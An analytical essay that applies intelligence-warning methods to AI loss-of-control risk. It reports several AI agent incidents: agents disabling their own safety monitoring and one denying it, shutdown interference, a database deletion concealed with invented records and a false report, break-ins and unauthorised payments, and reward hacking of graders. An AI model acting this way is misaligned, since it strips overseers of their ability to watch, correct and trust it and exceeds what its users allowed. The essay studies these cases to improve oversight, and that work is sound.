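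Heuer uses the example of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate had little diagnostic value, since he might have said so in any case. The assumption that Iraq would not want to provoke another American attack has its own row in the ACH table, just as a report would. This is the most promising feature of ACH for the problem Ben-Zvi described, because analysts have to examine the strategic assumption. But if four warning signs have the same innocent cause, giving each its own row still makes them look like four separate pieces of evidence.

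Controlled trials of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) have been discouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) asked 24 people to judge what had caused an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. ACH reduced the participants' tendency to favour their first explanation, but only among those without professional experience of analysis.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave fifty intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. One group had just been trained in ACH and used it, while the other had no ACH training and used whatever approach it liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. The error fell by 61 percent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities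 to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned fifty analysts to use ACH or not, then examined their written work. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps. The evidence that ACH reduced their bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent.

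These trials were small and used short, artificial tasks. None tested whether ACH can change a belief that an organisation has held for years, which is the case that matters most here. They still give good reason to doubt that filling in the table makes a forecast more accurate.

### The surprise of 7 October 2023

Fifty years after the Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence again believed that an enemy, this time Hamas, was deterred, and also that it was incapable of a large attack. Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza, in 2022 and 2023, which seemed to confirm that it was deterred. Yet in April 2022 military intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault across the border, which it called Jericho Walls, and in the weeks before the attack lookouts reported that Hamas was rehearsing it. In September 2023 the army reinforced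 the border for fear of a raid, and when none came, officers grew more confident that deterrence was working. On the last night Hamas activated hundreds of phones with Israeli SIM cards, but officials considered this a weak signal because earlier activations had not led to an attack. *Bringing Politics Back In* accepts that psychology and a culture hostile to dissent explain much of this, but argues that political priorities mattered too. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's far-right partners wanted to concentrate on the West Bank, and a quiet Hamas suited them, so the government had little reason to question the assumption. When intelligence chiefs warned in the spring and summer of 2023 that the conflict over his judicial reform was inviting war, Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated. In 1973, by contrast, Meir and Dayan had repeatedly asked Zeira how he could be so sure. The argument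 is persuasive about why nobody above the intelligence services challenged their assumption, but it explains less about Jericho Walls, which intelligence officers dismissed without reporting it to Netanyahu.

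## Does the lesson apply to early warning signs from AI?

Heuer's passage is about states that might go to war, not AI. Other people have compared warning signs of war with those from AI, but they rely more on the general practice of intelligence warning than on Heuer.

Jen Easterly worked in counterterrorism and cyberdefence, and led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025. In late August 2026 she published an article in The New York Times, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). It describes two recent incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent built by Anthropic tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to fool a person into running it. A group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI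 models, and took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own.

Neither incident did serious harm, and Easterly thinks this makes them easy to dismiss. She compares them with the reports that reached Washington in the summer of 2001, before the attacks of 11 September, when the CIA's director described the system as "blinking red". She wants a council of AI companies and security officials to meet weekly and examine incidents and near misses together. It would send a written assessment, with the evidence for and against each scenario, to one White House official with the authority to act.

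This would supply the review of accumulated evidence that US analysts never did before the 1973 war. But Easterly would have the council ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" is, which is only one hypothesis. Heuer's method would also include the mundane explanations in the table from the start.

### A warning scale for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, had already borrowed a method called "indications and warning", which US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies it to AI. Loss of control here means that an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

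They define an indicator as a type of behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour, in a laboratory or in real use. Heuer's "tactical indicator" is a specific report, so it corresponds to their "indication". Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing a goal that the system learned wrongly in training, and gradually drifting away from safe behaviour. They found documented cases of all seven, but acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both statements can be true, because nobody has shown how often these behaviours lead to loss of control.

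The paper also sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 the behaviour appears only in research, at level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, and at level 5 controls have failed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies today, and their own examples suggest why choosing one would be difficult. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database despite orders to change nothing, invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the deletion, and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. They count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore shows three of the four signs that open their description of level 4: three indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm. The fourth sign is widespread incidents, but this was a single incident that people quickly contained, which suggests level 2.

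In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem. That is a better test, and it would keep the database incident low on the scale. Level 0 has a different fault, because it requires that nobody has observed any of these behaviours, even in research. The scale can hardly return to zero as long as researchers keep trying to provoke them.

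### Assumptions on both sides

A strategic assumption about AI would be a broad belief about whether AI systems will escape human control, and under what conditions. At least two such beliefs could survive much contrary evidence.

One assumption is that misbehaviour by AI systems is an ordinary fault, which developers will fix in time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, holds a weaker view. In a 2025 remark that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, he said that loss of control would be very grave but concerned him less than hostile people misusing powerful AI. Someone who expects ordinary faults can explain each incident separately, as a badly worded instruction or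 a gap in testing, and each explanation may well be correct. Tkeshelashvili says that people often dismiss such behaviour in commercial products as "glitches".

The opposite belief is that advanced AI will by default turn against human aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom influentially argued that almost any final goal would give a superintelligent system reason to keep itself running and gather resources, which could conflict with human survival. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton is more cautious. He compares today's AI to a cute tiger cub and says people should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up.

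This belief can also survive contrary evidence. If a model behaves well in a safety test, a believer can reply that it recognised the test. That reply is reasonable, because researchers have found that models sometimes do behave differently when they recognise a test. But someone who gives it every time can learn almost nothing from good behaviour.

Heuer also noted that a theory can predict an event without saying when it will happen. It seemed well established, he wrote, that economic development and foreign ideas destabilise feudal societies. This implied that the Saudi monarchy would fall, but not when, and specialists on the country saw little or no threat to the royal family. A forecast that AI will turn on people has the same weakness if it names no date or level of capability, because years in which this doesn't happen can't count against it. The claim that developers will fix the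 problem in time is just as hard to refute.

### Two explanations for two incidents

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents. By 16 October it listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency its testers had not given it.

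On 20 October OpenAI described two more incidents from early that month. In each, an agent doing an internal coding task disabled or weakened the monitoring that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour. One agent then denied this to a human programmer. OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). It said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents followed their instructions too zealously. But it had no satisfying explanation and had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports.

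The two hypotheses predict different things, at least in principle:

| What to look at | If agents are over-persistent | If agents tend to evade monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Which restrictions they break | Whatever is in the way of the task | Monitoring more often than other restrictions that are equally in the way |
| Cases where monitoring does not hinder the task | They leave it alone | They sometimes weaken it anyway |
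| A clear order to leave monitoring alone | The behaviour almost stops | It continues, especially where a check seems unlikely |
| False statements afterwards | About as common as for other parts of the work | More common when the subject is monitoring |
| What they do next | They carry on with the task | They sometimes do things that the monitoring would have caught |

Every row of the table compares rates, so two incidents cannot settle the question. How strongly the false denial points to a motive depends on how often the same agent misreports harmless parts of its work. If the agent often does, OpenAI can infer little about motive from the denial, even though it looks like the most damning detail.

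OpenAI can find out, because it can run the same task many times with one thing changed. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, did something similar in 2025 with models that interfered with their own shutdown. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model interfered in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, models interfered less often, but some still did. Unclear instructions were therefore part of the cause but probably not all of it.

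The agents' written reasoning is another source of evidence. In the hospital case, the agent wrote repeatedly about whether the download was ethical, and in the cryptocurrency case, the agent described the money as "effectively abandoned". This looks more like over-persistence than hiding, because both agents noted a possible limit, wrote an excuse for passing it, and went ahead. But neither case was about monitoring, so they bear only indirectly on the October incidents. Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as evidence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the false denial, found a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

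Investigators also need records, because without them outsiders have only the developer's account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. It recommends that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

Knowing how training went wrong may not help us tell the hypotheses apart. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose essay Forlini quotes, thinks there is reason to believe that OpenAI's automated graders rewarded successful cheating. When a grader misses a cheat, it rewards the agent anyway, which makes the agent more likely to cheat that way again. Such training could produce either an agent that pushes through every obstacle or one that has learned to avoid being seen.

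Calling over-persistence "benign" also understates the problem. If an agent removes monitoring because the task seems to require it, its developer loses as much visibility as if the agent had meant to hide. Clearer instructions might fix over-persistence, but a developer would need monitoring that the agent cannot reach to guard against evasion. The motive matters less for the alert, since extra checks take little enough effort to be justified while the motive is still unknown.

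### Are people ignoring the signs?

This charge is common. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026) complained that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal".

OpenAI's statements partly support the charge. The company had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, which OpenAI considered similar to cases it had already shared. This is roughly how people fit a new report into an explanation they already hold. OpenAI discussed the wiki incident publicly only after Reuters reported it, and CTech notes that the company did not immediately explain the delay. OpenAI did say that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting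 such behaviour.

Still, OpenAI investigated the July break-in and found further cases, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company published six incidents and began a new internal process for reporting safety problems. It also cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. These steps are a real burden on the company, and a company that wanted to hide the evidence would not have published 19 cases.

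But an organization can disclose warning signs without reassessing the risk. AMAN reported Egypt's new weapons in full in 1973 and left its estimate unchanged. To judge whether OpenAI has done better, an outsider would need to know how likely the company thought a serious loss of control was before these incidents and how likely it thinks one is now, which a list of incidents doesn't show.

Even a more drastic step, such as delaying the training of a new model, would not settle whether a warning sign can change a developer's mind. It would show that the developer will give up some speed for safety, but it would be poor evidence of a changed mind unless an incident had prompted it. A company that already expects advanced AI to be dangerous can slow down without any report having contradicted its assumption.

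Governments have a mixed record as well. According to Easterly's *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* (2026), President Trump dropped an order on government review of new models hours before he was due to sign it, then signed a similar one with a shorter review. He did so before the July break-in, so the order cannot have been a response to it. Afterwards the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the break-in a "warning shot" and set out four priorities for policymakers (CNAS, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) shows that the break-in drew attention in Congress too. Yet Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune in September that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events.

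People have noticed the signs, often late, and have acted on some of them. Assumptions may have little to do with the remaining inaction. Writing about war, not AI, a former US intelligence officer argues in The Cipher Brief that warnings are often correct but still don't lead to a decision. The article's reasons are that acting on a false alarm has visible consequences, many leaders are poorly prepared to use probabilities, and nobody is responsible for turning a warning into action. Easterly's single accountable official would address the last problem, even if every analyst already believed the warnings.

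### How far the comparison holds

Heuer wrote in chapter 4 of his book that the most productive uses of comparisons like this one are "to suggest hypotheses and to highlight differences, not to draw conclusions". He thought inferences from a single analogy were probably more prone to error than most others. He cited the historian Ernest May, who found that policymakers tend to seize on the first analogy that comes to mind and so try to avoid the previous generation's mistakes. In the 1930s, for example, American leaders followed a policy of isolation that would have suited the First World War.

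The argument over 11 September illustrates the danger. Easterly draws the official lesson, that there was a failure of imagination. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) argues the opposite, that officials had imagined too many threats, especially cyberattacks and biological terrorism, and did not know which to concentrate on. He considers warnings about rogue AI the same kind of distraction. Both accounts could be partly true of 2001, but neither can be used to predict what OpenAI's agents will do.

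The most damaging difference is that there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Analysts knew from many past crossings that armies bring up bridging equipment before they cross a canal. Nobody can check which of the seven indicators precedes a catastrophic loss of control, or how often the same behaviour occurs without one following. Researchers could at least check whether misbehaviour in tests predicts smaller incidents in real use, though a good predictor of small failures may not predict large ones.

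The AI case also has no single adversary and no date of attack. Israel was watching two armies whose hostility nobody doubted, and it had to judge whether they would attack that week. With AI, many companies build many systems, and part of the question is whether any of those systems has hostile aims. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect people to lose control of AI gradually, perhaps with no moment at which a warning clearly comes true. That also makes a false alarm hard to recognise, because there is no date by which the warning should have come true. Israel, by contrast, could conclude by the summer of 1973 that the spring attack had not come.

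Many of the signs come from tests that researchers designed to provoke them, so the number of signs rises with the number of people looking, even if the models stay the same. Like a war game, a provoked failure shows what a system can do under pressure, but it is weaker evidence of what the system will do in ordinary use. AI researchers do have a large advantage if they use it, because they can rerun a test under changed conditions, while intelligence analysts could never rerun October 1973 without the Egyptian exercise. What a model does during a test can also have effects outside the test. OpenAI's agents were under evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face.

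Finally, the developers hold most of the evidence and have a stake in how others read it. The nearest parallel is AMAN's monopoly on national assessments, though AMAN had no product to sell. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said in October that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public. Outsiders had little means of checking this. Many would suspect a company of preferring the "benign" reading, while Lawson suspects that the "rogue agents" story is the industry's own hype. Either way, the developer should not decide alone which row of the table an incident belongs in, and the logs would be more useful to someone without a commercial stake in the answer.
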